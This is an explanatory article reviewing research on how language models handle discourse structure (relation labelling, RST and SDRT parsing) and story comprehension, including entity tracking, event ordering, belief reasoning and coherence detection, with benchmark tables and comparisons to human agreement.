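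Annotation conventions probably explain a large part of those 32 points. When a pair has two defensible labels, a team of annotators may still consistently prefer one, and a fine-tuned system can learn that preference from thousands of examples. The best such system was small, so it probably did not understand the texts much better than GPT-5-mini did. Adding labelled examples to the prompt had mixed effects, greatly helping GPT-5.5 on the Minecraft dialogues but making GPT-5 worse in DiscoTrack.

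DiscoTrack also provides the best evidence that labeling conventions don't fully explain the models' errors. Bu and colleagues asked two people to solve 30 random examples of each of the 11 English tasks, with the same texts and context that the models received. The two people scored higher than every model, including GPT-5, on every task. If unfamiliar labels were the only problem, they should have had similar trouble, unless they already knew labels of this kind.

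With 30 examples, a score near 50% could easily be off by 18 points, so the size of the human lead on any one task is uncertain. But people beat the best model on all 11 tasks, which would happen only about once in 2,000 tries if the two were equally good. People also made mistakes on every task, which Bu and colleagues attribute partly to rules specific to each dataset.

Inconsistent labels explain at most two-fifths of GPT-5-mini's lost points on the PDTB, and labeling conventions probably explain much of the rest. The model may have lost the remaining points because it misunderstood the text. To measure how often this happens, researchers could show readers the model's label and the official one, without revealing which is which, and ask whether each is defensible.

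## Building the discourse structure of a whole text

In the relation-labelling tests, the system was given two stretches of text and only had to name the link between them. A parser for whole texts also has to find the pieces and decide which ones belong together. Researchers mostly use two frameworks for this. RST represents a text as a tree, while Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) represents it as a graph, which suits conversations better.

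### Nuclei, satellites and the tree

An RST analysis starts by cutting the text into EDUs. The example text has four:

1. Kim pushed Mary.
2. She fell.
3. The teacher did not see it,
4. so Kim was not punished.

The analyst then joins neighbouring units into larger ones until a single unit covers the whole text. At each join, the analyst names the relation and decides which part is the nucleus, the more central part, and which is the satellite. In units 3 and 4, the lack of punishment is the nucleus because it is the outcome, and the fact that the teacher did not see is the satellite that explains it. If both parts matter equally, as in a list, both are nuclei.

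This is one reasonable tree for the example:

| Parts joined | Nucleus | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Result |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | Cause |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | both | Sequence |

Another analyst might make the fall the nucleus of the first pair, or treat that pair as background to the second. The number of possible trees also grows very quickly as a text gets longer. Even without labels, there are 5 possible trees over four units and 4,862 over ten. The newspaper articles in the standard English test set average about 62 units.

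### Shift and reduce

Many parsers build the tree from the bottom up with two actions. "Shift" takes the next unit of the text and puts it on top of a pile, the stack. "Reduce" joins the top two items on the stack and labels the join. The example text takes seven steps:

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift | 1 |
| 2 | Shift | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Reduce: Result, nucleus first | 1–2 |
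| 4 | Shift | 1–2, 3 |
| 5 | Shift | 1–2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Reduce: Cause, nucleus second | 1–2, 3–4 |
| 7 | Reduce: Sequence, two nuclei | 1–4 |

A text of n units always takes n shifts and n − 1 reduces, so the parser only decides when to reduce and which label to use. In this example, the choice after step 2 matters most. If the parser shifts all four units before it reduces anything, it can only build 3–4, then 2–4, then 1–4. In that tree, the fall is grouped with the teacher and the punishment, and the push is separate.

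A top-down parser instead splits the whole text at the most likely point, then keeps splitting the parts until only single units are left.

### Scoring a tree

Suppose the tree in the first table is the reference and the parser attaches each unit to everything after it. The reference has the groups 1–2, 3–4 and 1–4, and the parser has 3–4, 2–4 and 1–4. Two of the parser's three groups match the reference, so its span score is 67%. The match on 1–4 was guaranteed, because every tree has a group that covers the whole text.

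*eRST* (2024) sets out three stricter scores. The nuclearity score requires the right group and the right nucleus, the relation score requires the right group and the right relation, and the full score requires the right group, nucleus and relation. If the parser labels 3–4 correctly but treats everything after the push as an elaboration of it, the full score is 33% because only one of the three groups is completely right.

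An older scoring scheme gives higher scores for the same trees because it also counts the single units, which are always right if the parser receives them as input. In the example, this raises the span score from 67% to 83%. In *How much progress have we made on RST discourse parsing?* (2017), Morey, Muller and Asher rescored nine parsers the same way and found that most of the recently reported progress came from differences in how the scoring was implemented.

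The two scoring schemes still cause confusion. *Fast Rhetorical Structure Theory Discourse Parsing* (2015) reported 55.1 for relations, the same number as the best full score in October 2026. But the 2015 parser was given the correct units and scored under the older, more generous scheme, while the 2026 parser found the units itself. On the stricter full score, with correct units, *RST Parsing from Scratch* (2021) lists 44.6 for a parser from 2014. The best parsers in the 2026 study reach about 57, so parsers have made real but slow progress in twelve years.

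### Three kinds of parser

The 2026 score comes from Gessler and Zeldes, who tested three kinds of parser on two English corpora. The RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT) consists of 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles and uses 18 broad relations. GUM covers 16 genres of writing and speech and uses 32 finer relations. They trained the parsers on 309 RST-DT articles and 211 GUM documents, and tested them on 38 and 32 respectively.

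Traditional parsers add small specialised components to an encoder. The strongest of these parsers, DMRST, cuts the text into units, then builds the tree from the top down, comparing possible split points at each step.

The second kind is a language model fine-tuned to write the tree, either as shift and reduce actions or as nested brackets. It copies the text with a special action, and the software blocks any output that would not form a valid tree.

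The third kind is a large model with no extra training. Its prompt contains the list of labels and five worked examples. The model first marks the boundaries between units, then builds a tree over those units in response to a second prompt.

These are the main results when the parsers start from plain text:

| Parser | Parameters | Segmentation, RST-DT | Span, RST-DT | Full, RST-DT | Full, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
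| DMRST on the Ettin encoder | 150 million | 96.0 | 72.5 | 48.6 | 40.3 |
| The same | 400 million | 96.7 | 75.2 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| The same | 1 billion | 96.5 | 75.7 | 52.0 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 1 billion | 96.7 | 65.9 | 45.7 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 31 billion | 98.2 | 76.7 | 55.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 3.6, fine-tuned | 27 billion | 98.2 | 76.3 | 54.9 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 1.6 trillion | 66.3 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
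| Qwen 3.5, prompted | 397 billion | 89.4 | 54.4 | 24.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, prompted | 122 billion | 86.5 | 40.7 | 17.5 | 10.0 |

The fine-tuned language models in the table wrote shift and reduce actions. Every model scored lower when it wrote brackets instead, and Gemma 4's full score on RST-DT fell from 55.1 to 47.5. The same model with the same training data can therefore score much higher or lower depending on the output format.

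Gessler and Zeldes trained and tested each parser only once, but repeated runs of their German parser differed by up to 3.5 points. They expect less variation in English because the corpora are larger, but gaps of less than a point in the table are probably noise. They also did not check whether the test trees, some of which are public, were in the language models' training data.

### From 98 to 55

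It may seem odd that a parser can find the units almost perfectly and still get little more than half of the tree right. For Gemma 4 on RST-DT, the 44.9 lost points divide up as follows:

- Segmentation errors cost 2.1 points, since the full score rises to 57.2 when the parser receives the correct units.
- Wrong groups cost 22.2 points, even with the correct units.
- The remaining 20.6 points are for correct groups with the wrong nucleus or relation.

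Segmentation errors lead to grouping errors because each boundary can be the edge of several groups. If a parser misses the boundary before "so" in the example text, it treats units 3 and 4 as one and loses the group 3–4. If it still finds 1–2 and 1–4, its span F1 is 0.80. If it misses the boundary between units 2 and 3 instead, it loses both 1–2 and 3–4, and its F1 is at most 0.40.

The trained parsers found at least 99.7% of the boundaries that follow the end of a sentence. The difficult boundaries are inside sentences, with no punctuation to mark them. On RST-DT, the largest encoder found 92.8% of these, and the two large decoders found 97.0% and 97.9%. In one error on GUM, the encoder split "admitted as much and conceded so in its closing argument" before "so", apparently because it treated "so" as a connective, as it is in the example text.

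Because of such errors, the DMRST parsers scored 3.0 to 4.5 points lower on RST-DT when they had to find the units themselves. In Chinese, where segmentation was worst, the encoder's full score fell from 44.9 to 31.8. Gessler and Zeldes suggest using a decoder to find the units and an encoder to build the tree.

### Encoders and decoders of the same size

The matched encoder and decoder versions of Ettin allow a closer comparison. These are their full scores from plain text:

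| Parameters | Encoder, RST-DT | Decoder, RST-DT | Encoder, GUM | Decoder, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 48.6 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 19.2 |
| 400 million | 52.5 | 35.3 | 46.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 billion | 52.0 | 39.6 | 46.3 | 27.9 |

The smallest encoder beat the largest decoder on both corpora. But the encoders stopped improving at 400 million parameters, while the decoders were still improving at a billion.

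Part of the gap may come from the parsers built on the two versions, which also differ. The encoder's parser only has to choose split points and labels, whereas the decoder has to generate a long sequence of actions while keeping track of its position. But T5Gemma 2, a fine-tuned encoder-decoder model, generated the same kind of actions and scored 51.4 on RST-DT, compared with 45.7 for the decoder Gemma 3. T5Gemma 2 has about twice as many parameters, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Still, the result suggests that processing text in both directions helps even when the model has to generate the tree as a sequence of actions.

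### Why the prompted models did so badly

DeepSeek V4 Pro has about ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest encoder but scored 20 points lower on RST-DT. Several features of the test made it hard for large language models, so the result is not strong evidence that they can't follow the structure of a text.

DeepSeek's output was malformed for 9 of the 38 articles, and each of these counted as zero. If the nine were of average length, it scored at most about 37 on the others, still well below 48.6. If they were mostly long articles, the zeros lowered its overall score more. The zeros probably also explain most of its poor segmentation score.

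The software let the two Qwen models write only valid trees. They still scored 24.0 and 17.5, so invalid output is not the whole problem. Both could also reason freely for up to 49,152 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) before answering. Gessler and Zeldes do not say whether DeepSeek could do the same.

The format of the answer greatly affected the results. In an early trial, the smaller Qwen's full score rose from 14.7 to 28.1 when it wrote out the text of each unit as it shifted it, instead of writing only the actions. This comparison covers the 29 articles that both versions could parse. When Gessler and Zeldes let the larger Qwen write without restrictions, it failed on 13 of the 38 RST-DT articles and 30 of the 32 GUM documents. A model could plausibly read an article well and still make mistakes in a sequence of more than a hundred actions.

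The models also had little chance to learn the annotators' habits, since they saw only five labelled documents while the trained parsers saw 309. They had to choose among 42 combinations of nucleus and relation. When Sediqin and Argamon gave a language model one correct pair of units at a time, it scored 0.79 on nuclearity even without labelled examples. The pairs came from another part of RST-DT, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but judging one pair is clearly much easier than producing a whole tree.

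Gessler and Zeldes excluded closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because others could not reliably reproduce the results. So their study shows that prompting is currently a poor way to get RST trees from large open models, but it does not show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Where the trees go wrong

The trained parsers are good at small groups and bad at large ones. This table shows how many of the groups in the RST-DT reference trees they found when they had the correct units (in %):

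| Units in the group | Groups in the test | Ettin encoder, 1 billion | Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | Ettin decoder, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 3–4 | 657 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 76.7 |
| 5–8 | 379 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 46.7 |
| 9–16 | 208 | 58.7 | 53.8 | 24.0 |
| 17–32 | 143 | 54.5 | 44.8 | 16.1 |
| 33 or more | 103 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 32.0 |

More than 60% of the groups have four units or fewer, so the overall span score mostly measures success on short passages. A parser with a span score near 80 may still misjudge how the main parts of an article are related. The small decoder's score unexpectedly recovers in the last row, perhaps because many of the largest groups run from near the start of an article to its end, so even a crude default matches some of them.

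To find a large group, a parser has to identify where a topic starts and ends over several paragraphs, usually without a connective. A mistake on a small group can also make the correct larger one impossible. When Gessler and Zeldes let the fine-tuned language models keep six candidate trees open at once, the best models did not improve, so committing too early to one tree is probably not the main cause of the errors.

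Every system did better on relations with a connective, such as "because", than on those without one, although for the prompted Qwen models the difference could have been chance. These scores measure whether a parser attached each unit to the right place, regardless of the label it chose. The Ettin encoder beat its matched decoder by about 15 points on both kinds of relation, so its advantage does not come from making better use of connectives.

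Speech was harder than writing for every system except DeepSeek, whose result covers only the 17 GUM documents it could parse. The parsers also found units less reliably in speech, but only by about a point.

The scores in four other languages were much lower than in English:

| Language | Training documents | Encoder, full | Qwen 3.6, full | Encoder, full, correct units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 116 | 27.4 | 18.6 | 33.1 |
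| German | 141 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 23.1 |
| Persian | 120 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| Chinese | 40 | 31.8 | 22.4 | 44.9 |

The encoder, XLM-R, is an older multilingual model with 270 million parameters, but it beat a decoder a hundred times its size in three of the four languages. The shortage of labelled texts can't be the only reason for the low scores, because Chinese had the fewest training documents and the best score with correct units, while German had the most documents and the worst score. The corpora also differ in genre and in their lists of relations, so the table does not show which language is hardest to parse.

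### How far people agree on trees

A full score of 55 sounds poor until we compare it with people. *RST Parsing from Scratch* gives the agreement between human annotators on RST-DT, using the stricter scoring:

| | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 78.7 | 66.8 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| Ettin encoder, 1 billion, correct units | 79.5 | 69.1 | 58.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion, correct units | 78.3 | 68.2 | 58.6 | 57.3 |
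| Gemma 4, 31 billion, from plain text | 76.7 | 66.4 | 56.4 | 55.1 |

The best parsers match the reference trees about as well as a second human annotator does. They also do about as well as people on segmentation. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017) reports human agreement of 98.3, and the best parsers now score 98.2.

The human and machine scores may come from different articles. According to *W-RST* (2021), a second linguist annotated only 53 of the 385 articles in RST-DT, and the parsers' test set has 38. As with relation labels, a trained parser can learn the annotators' habits, so matching human agreement does not prove that it understands the text as well as a person does. But because the scores match, we can't count all 45 missing points as misreading.

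*W-RST* reports that the two linguists built 1,354 identical groups and agreed on the nucleus in 1,139 of them, or 84%. The trained parsers in the table do about as well, with the right nucleus in roughly 87% of the groups they find. In 140 of the linguists' 215 disagreements, one thought both parts were equally central and the other did not. In the other 75, they chose opposite parts as the nucleus. Most of the disagreements are therefore about emphasis and could arise without either linguist misunderstanding the text.

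People probably find large groups harder too. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* reports 83% human agreement on trees for single sentences, well above any of the relation scores for whole texts, although the scoring may differ. A better test would measure human agreement separately for each group size to show whether parsers fail on large groups more often than people disagree about them.

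Such measurements are rare because they take a lot of work. *GENTLE* (2023), a test corpus with eight unusual genres, measured human agreement on other kinds of annotation but not on RST trees, because that would have required annotating entire documents a second time.

The prompted models, which score 28 or lower, agree with the reference far less than a second linguist does, so human disagreement can't explain most of their errors. However, the models had only a list of labels and five examples, without the annotation guidelines the linguist had.

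### Conversations as graphs

A tree allows each unit only one place, which is often too restrictive for a conversation. Li and Carenini give an example from STAC, a corpus of chats between people playing the board game *The Settlers of Catan*. A player asks whether anyone has clay and adds that she has wheat and wood to offer. Three others say no, and her reply, "oh well", responds to all three refusals at once.

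SDRT handles this with a graph in which each message is a point and labelled arrows connect it to earlier messages. An arrow labelled as a question and its answer runs from the question to each refusal, and an arrow labelled as an acknowledgement runs from each refusal to "oh well". A graph can also include events outside the conversation, such as a roll of the dice, and can treat several messages as one unit.

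Researchers usually report a link score, which counts arrows between the right messages, and a full score, which also requires the right label. The clay exchange has nine arrows because two of the players add a few words to their refusals. A parser that connects "oh well" only to the last refusal but gets everything else right finds seven of the nine arrows and adds no wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 0.88.

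Most current systems build the graph one message at a time. They receive the conversation so far, the arrows they have already drawn and the new message, and then add arrows to it. Li and Carenini tested models this way on STAC without any worked examples:

| System | Links | Full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 66.0 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 38.7 |
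| Llama 3, 8 billion, fine-tuned | 77.5 | 60.7 |

GPT-5-mini gave the right label to 59% of the links it found, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. If it had matched that accuracy, its full score would have been about 52, so labelling accounts for more than half of the 22-point gap. The earlier problem of unfamiliar labels therefore applies here too. Human annotators also agreed less on the relations in STAC (a kappa of 0.58) than on the links (0.72).

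When Li and Carenini replaced the model's earlier discourse links with the correct ones, its scores improved only modestly, so earlier mistakes had a limited effect on later ones. Length was a bigger problem. GPT-5-mini's performance was fairly stable with up to 16 earlier messages but dropped sharply beyond that.

In the newest results, on the Minecraft dialogues, GPT-5.5 came close to a fine-tuned model once it was given four labelled dialogues as examples. Tomisaki and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 on STAC, so it is unclear whether examples would help as much in a less predictable conversation. Their fine-tuned model scored only 0.60 on STAC, and they wondered why this was so far below the 0.78 reported for the original system in 2024. Li and Carenini list the original system at 77.5 for links and 60.7 for the full structure, so Tomisaki and colleagues probably compared their full-structure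 score with its link score.

One of their experiments tested what the fine-tuned parser relies on. In the English dialogues, they first replaced the words of all earlier messages with a placeholder, leaving only the new message and the arrows linking the earlier ones. The parser's score fell from 0.81 to 0.75. They then restored the words and removed the arrows, and the score fell to 0.38. The score for Narration, which links one instruction to the next, fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

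The parser could thus predict most of the structure without access to what anyone had said before. This is possible because the dialogues follow a routine in which one player gives an instruction, the other places some blocks, and the first approves or corrects the result. The pattern of earlier arrows shows where the players are in this routine, so the parser can use it as a shortcut.

The experiment may understate how much the words matter. Tomisaki and colleagues trained the parser with the arrows present, and a parser trained without them might have learned to use the words instead. They also did not repeat the test with GPT-5.5, which had only four dialogues to learn the routine from.

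## Following a short story

A correct discourse tree for the example text groups the push with the fall and labels the fall as the result of the push. It leaves out that Mary ends up on the ground and that the teacher still doesn't know what Kim did. Anyone who has followed the story knows both without being told.

### Where, when, why and what for

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, complained that researchers were testing comprehension without first deciding what a reader should comprehend. For most benchmarks, people read a text and wrote questions about it, preferably hard ones. But people rarely think to ask about what seems obvious to them, and a machine may have missed those things.

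Psychologists have found that readers of stories mainly attend to places, the order of events, causes and motives. Dunietz and colleagues turned this into four kinds of question that any system should be able to answer about a story. For the example text, they could look like this:

| Kind | Question | Answer | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where is Mary after the push? | On the ground | People who fall usually land on the ground |
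| Temporal | Did Mary fall before or after Kim pushed her? | After | Stories usually tell events in order |
| Causal | Why did Mary fall and not stay on her feet? | The push knocked her off balance | Pushes can make people lose their balance |
| Motivational | Why did the teacher not punish Kim? | The teacher didn't know about the push | Teachers can punish only what they know about |

The motivational questions cover beliefs and feelings as well as aims. A good reader should also notice when the text doesn't answer a question, such as why Kim pushed Mary.

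"Why" questions are the hardest to mark because they have many acceptable answers. Dunietz and colleagues treat each one as a comparison between what happened and what could have happened instead. In their example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in, and the question is why he ran inside rather than staying outside. A full answer is a chain of reasons: it is raining, things outside get wet, running into the house would put Rover inside, and dogs prefer to stay dry. When five annotators wrote such answers for 12 stories, they mostly gave similar causes but divided the chains into steps differently.

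### Early tests

Some older benchmarks cover parts of this list. MCTest, from 2013, has multiple-choice questions about invented stories, so a system can't look up the answers elsewhere. bAbI, from 2016, has short texts and questions that a program generated by simulating characters moving around. Dunietz and colleagues thought some of its 20 tasks, such as those on time, position and motivation, came closest to their own proposal, but they found the texts unrealistically simple. In Story Cloze, also from 2016, a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses the right ending.

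Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the options can give away the answer. Dunietz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kaushik and Lipton in which systems sometimes did well without seeing the passage.

For their own test, they took two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students, and wrote 201 multiple-choice questions of the four kinds. Each question came with at least one reworded version that asked for the same information. They gave the test to two colleagues and to XLNet, one of the best language models of 2019:

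| | Guessing | XLNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question counted separately | 15% | 37% | 96% |
| All versions of a question must be right | 4% | 20% | 93% |

XLNet had scored 82% on RACE's own exam questions, so it could pass an exam on such stories and still miss most of the obvious facts in them. The size of the drop is less certain because the test covers only two stories, and Dunietz and colleagues wrote its wrong answers to be tempting, often by reusing words from the passage. XLNet also predates every chatbot in use today.

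Small models now do fairly well on Story Cloze. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report that on the English part of a multilingual version, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) scored 82.7% and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) scored 85.0%. On the Hindi part, the same models scored 64% and 68%. Both models are from 2024 and far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, which probably score higher. But even a perfect score would not show which facts of a story a model had followed, since one clue may be enough to reject the wrong ending.

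### Keeping track of things

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a more direct test in 2023. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes changes to them. For example, Box 1 starts with a peach, then somebody adds a watch and moves an apple there from Box 0. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains the" with all three objects. Early models could do some of this, and those trained on code did much better.

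A person would probably picture the boxes and update that picture with every sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a picture inside CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict which box each object was in, using the model's internal state just before it answered. For objects mentioned in the text, these classifiers were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Other classifiers, which predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about, were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

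The model apparently gathers the relevant facts all at once, after it is clear which box matters, instead of keeping track of the boxes as it reads. This can work in principle, because the model can still use the whole text when it answers.

The trouble comes from the way it handles removal. When the text has somebody remove a jar from Box 2, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the jar, and the tag later makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box. In the original test this does no harm, because there is only one jar. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should cause mistakes. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object:

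| Situation | Example | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not in the box named | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

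The first situation is a poor test of reading, because an instruction to take a hat out of a box that doesn't contain one looks like a slip, and a sensible reader might conclude that the hat is gone. The pills are better evidence, since taking one from Box 0 clearly leaves the other where it was. The models apply the removal to every box instead of only Box 0, which resembles misjudging the scope of a "not". When Tang and colleagues erased the tag in the failed pill cases, the missing pill reappeared in the answer about three-quarters of the time, so the tag causes most of these errors.

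Both models are old, and both had to answer without writing anything down first. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because each step covers a shorter stretch of text. CodeLlama encodes which box an object was removed from, but this information gets weaker as the list of changes grows. A reasoning model that wrote out each box's contents after every change would largely avoid this problem.

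### Putting events in order

One way to test whether a model can follow the order of events is to shuffle the sentences of a story and ask for the original order. Li and Carenini included this task in their benchmark, BeDiscovER. These are the percentages of texts that each system restored perfectly:

| | GPT-5-mini, high effort | DeepSeek-R1 | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence everyday stories | 75.7 | 77.1 | 89.1 |
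| SIND, another set of short narratives | 35.0 | 36.4 | 55.6 |
| Film plots from Wikipedia | 23.0 | 23.8 | 25.8 |

Five sentences can go in 120 different orders, so 76% is far above chance. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. In one of the everyday stories, Tom lends a friend his phone, and the friend keeps using it and draining the battery. In the original order, Tom gets the phone back "way later" and it dies shortly after. If the last two sentences are swapped, the phone dies while the friend has it and Tom gets it back way later. The scoring counts this order as wrong, although it makes at least as much sense.

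Many of GPT-5-mini's mistakes were probably small, such as swapping two neighbouring sentences, which leaves three out of five in place. It restored 76% of the stories perfectly and put 87% of all sentences in the right position, so it must have placed nearly half the sentences correctly in the stories it got wrong. The fine-tuned system may have done better partly by learning how the writers of these stories liked to arrange them.

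Length makes the task much harder. Across the benchmark's seven datasets, which include scientific abstracts, GPT-5-mini never perfectly restored the order of a text of more than 17 sentences. It put about 15% of the sentences in such texts in the right position, compared with 30–40% for a fine-tuned system on texts of similar length.

A second task uses news articles with two marked events. The model must classify whether the first happened before, after or at the same time as the second, whether one includes the other, or whether the order is unclear. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 43, compared with 70 for the best fine-tuned system. When the events were further apart in the article, the scores fell to 37 and 58.

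This looks odd next to the 88% that GPT-5-mini scored on arithmetic with dates. One of those questions is when a war ended if it began in 360 BC and lasted eight years. The answer, 352 BC, depends on the fact that BC years count down, but everything else needed is in the question. News articles often leave out when things happened, so the reader has to infer this from general knowledge, such as that an investigation usually follows the crime.

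The labels cause difficulties too. GPT-5-mini could generally tell which of two events came first, but it mostly struggled with events that overlapped, coincided or included one another. In one article, a retired Hungarian astronaut is leaving for the United States to start a new career and will move to his company's headquarters there. The expected label for "leaving" and "move" is "simultaneous", but arguably he has to leave before he can move in, or leaving is part of moving. Annotators of the first set of articles agreed with a kappa of only 0.56 to 0.64.

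But as with discourse relations, inconsistent labels can't explain the gap of more than 20 points to the fine-tuned systems on both sets. Nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from misreading the text and how much from unfamiliar labeling conventions. GPT-5-mini did use the text between distant events. When Li and Carenini kept only the sentences containing the two events, scores fell by 2 to 9 points across the models on distant pairs and rose slightly on closer ones.

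### Who knows what

Kim escapes punishment because the teacher doesn't know about the push. To understand this, a reader has to distinguish what happened from what each character believes.

Psychologists test this ability in children with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy on a bed and leaves the room, and Anne hides the toy under the bed. When asked where Sally will look first when she comes back, adults say on the bed, but children younger than about four and a half tend to say under it, because they know the toy is there.

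In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered this question correctly every time. But the story is famous and was very likely in the models' training data, so Getachew and Saparov wrote StorySim, a program that generates new stories in which characters walk between rooms. When a character leaves a room, only the others in that room can see where they are going. On new stories with five events, the same number as in Sally and Anne, GPT-4 got 75% right and DeepSeek-R1 87%. At least part of their perfect scores therefore probably came from training on the original.

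A harder version has 100 events and asks questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The answer depends on three of the events:

1. Bob, Charlie and Alice are in the same room, and both men see Alice leave for a second room.
2. Charlie later meets Alice without Bob and sees her leave for a third room.
3. Bob knows nothing about that meeting, so he thinks Charlie still believes that Alice is in the second room.

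For comparison, the models also had to say where Alice went when all three had been together. This version has the same answer but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Every model did better on it, including GPT-5.4, which Getachew and Saparov added in a 2026 revision and which got 81 of 100 right. On the version with beliefs, GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4 were only nine points apart.

Beliefs therefore make the questions harder, but they don't explain all the mistakes. GPT-5.4 missed 19 questions that only required finding the right moment among a hundred almost identical movements. It got 10 of those 19 right when the question was about beliefs, which would be strange if its mistakes came from a consistent inability to follow beliefs. Twelve students got 96% of belief questions about StorySim stories right, so people can answer them with some patience. GPT-5.4's result may also depend on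 how long it could reason, since reasoning time made a large difference to GPT-5 on garden-path sentences.

The older models failed in different ways. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information, although the prompt stated that it did. DeepSeek-R1 went through the movements one by one, lost track, started again and often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of the tested models at answering where Bob thinks Alice is, but the worst at answering where Bob thinks Charlie thinks she is. It often named the room where the characters had first met.

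StorySim can also test whether a model recognises what a character wants. In one story, Bob enters three places in a row, each time after Frank, and the model has to say whom Bob is trying to follow. Every model scored lowest on this kind of question. The question may not be entirely fair, because most movements in the story are random and Bob could be going the same way by chance.

### Noticing that a story doesn't make sense

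If Mary is a vegetarian at the start of a story and later orders a cheeseburger, most readers will wonder why. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested whether language models detect such inconsistencies. They used 25 stories, each in two versions that differ only in one passage near the beginning, so that a later sentence fits one version and conflicts with the other. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for reading experiments, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude.

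Six open models rated how coherent each story was, from 1 to 7, in response to 30 different prompts:

| Model | Coherent version | Incoherent version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, reasoning | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion, reasoning | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.6 | 6.6 |

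(The paper gives the largest gap as 1.66 points, but its own ratings differ by 1.86.)

High ratings for the incoherent stories are sometimes reasonable. Mary may have stopped being a vegetarian, and a man might wear faded jeans to dinner at a formal restaurant, though it would be odd. The study compares the models with people's reading times, not their ratings, so we don't know how people would have used the same scale. Still, a reader who notices the problem should rate the incoherent version clearly lower, and three of the six models rated it barely lower. The reasoning models also flagged problems that weren't there. For example, Qwen3 described it as a bit odd that a character who goes for walks also does other workouts.

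The two versions were easier to tell apart from the models' internal states than from their answers. Classifiers were right 80% to 96% of the time when they used a model's state just after the conflicting sentence, and 60% to 82% of the time when they used its state at the end of the story. Similarly, in the test of who deceived whom, Llama 2's probabilities were right more often than its replies. But de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have detected surprising words rather than incoherence. A model can give "cheeseburger" a low probability after "vegetarian" without understanding that vegetarians don't eat cheeseburgers.

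The study also concludes that models are more sensitive to events that don't suit the setting, such as the jeans, than to behaviour that doesn't suit the character, such as the cheeseburger. Part of the evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. In the large Llama model, a conflict with the setting raised the perplexity of the sentence from 16 to 31, and a conflict with a character's traits raised it from 6 to 12. The first increase is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases. Across the six models, it rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 for settings and 1.5 to 2.2 for characters, so there was little difference in the proportional increases. The classifiers did generally work better on settings, but there were only 10 setting stories and 15 character stories.

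### Plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, set a harder version of this task using fairy tales, myths and other old stories. They made the plot holes as follows:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and picks out facts from the first act that matter later.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story with one of these facts reversed.
3. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, which now contradict it.
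4. GPT-4o discards cases in which it finds no contradiction, and at least three people check each of the rest.

About 70% of the stories passed the last check. The final test has 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words. A second set contains 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words. The systems had to say whether each story contained a contradiction (accuracy in %):

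| | Short stories | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 56 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in writing | 64 | 56 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62 | 56 |
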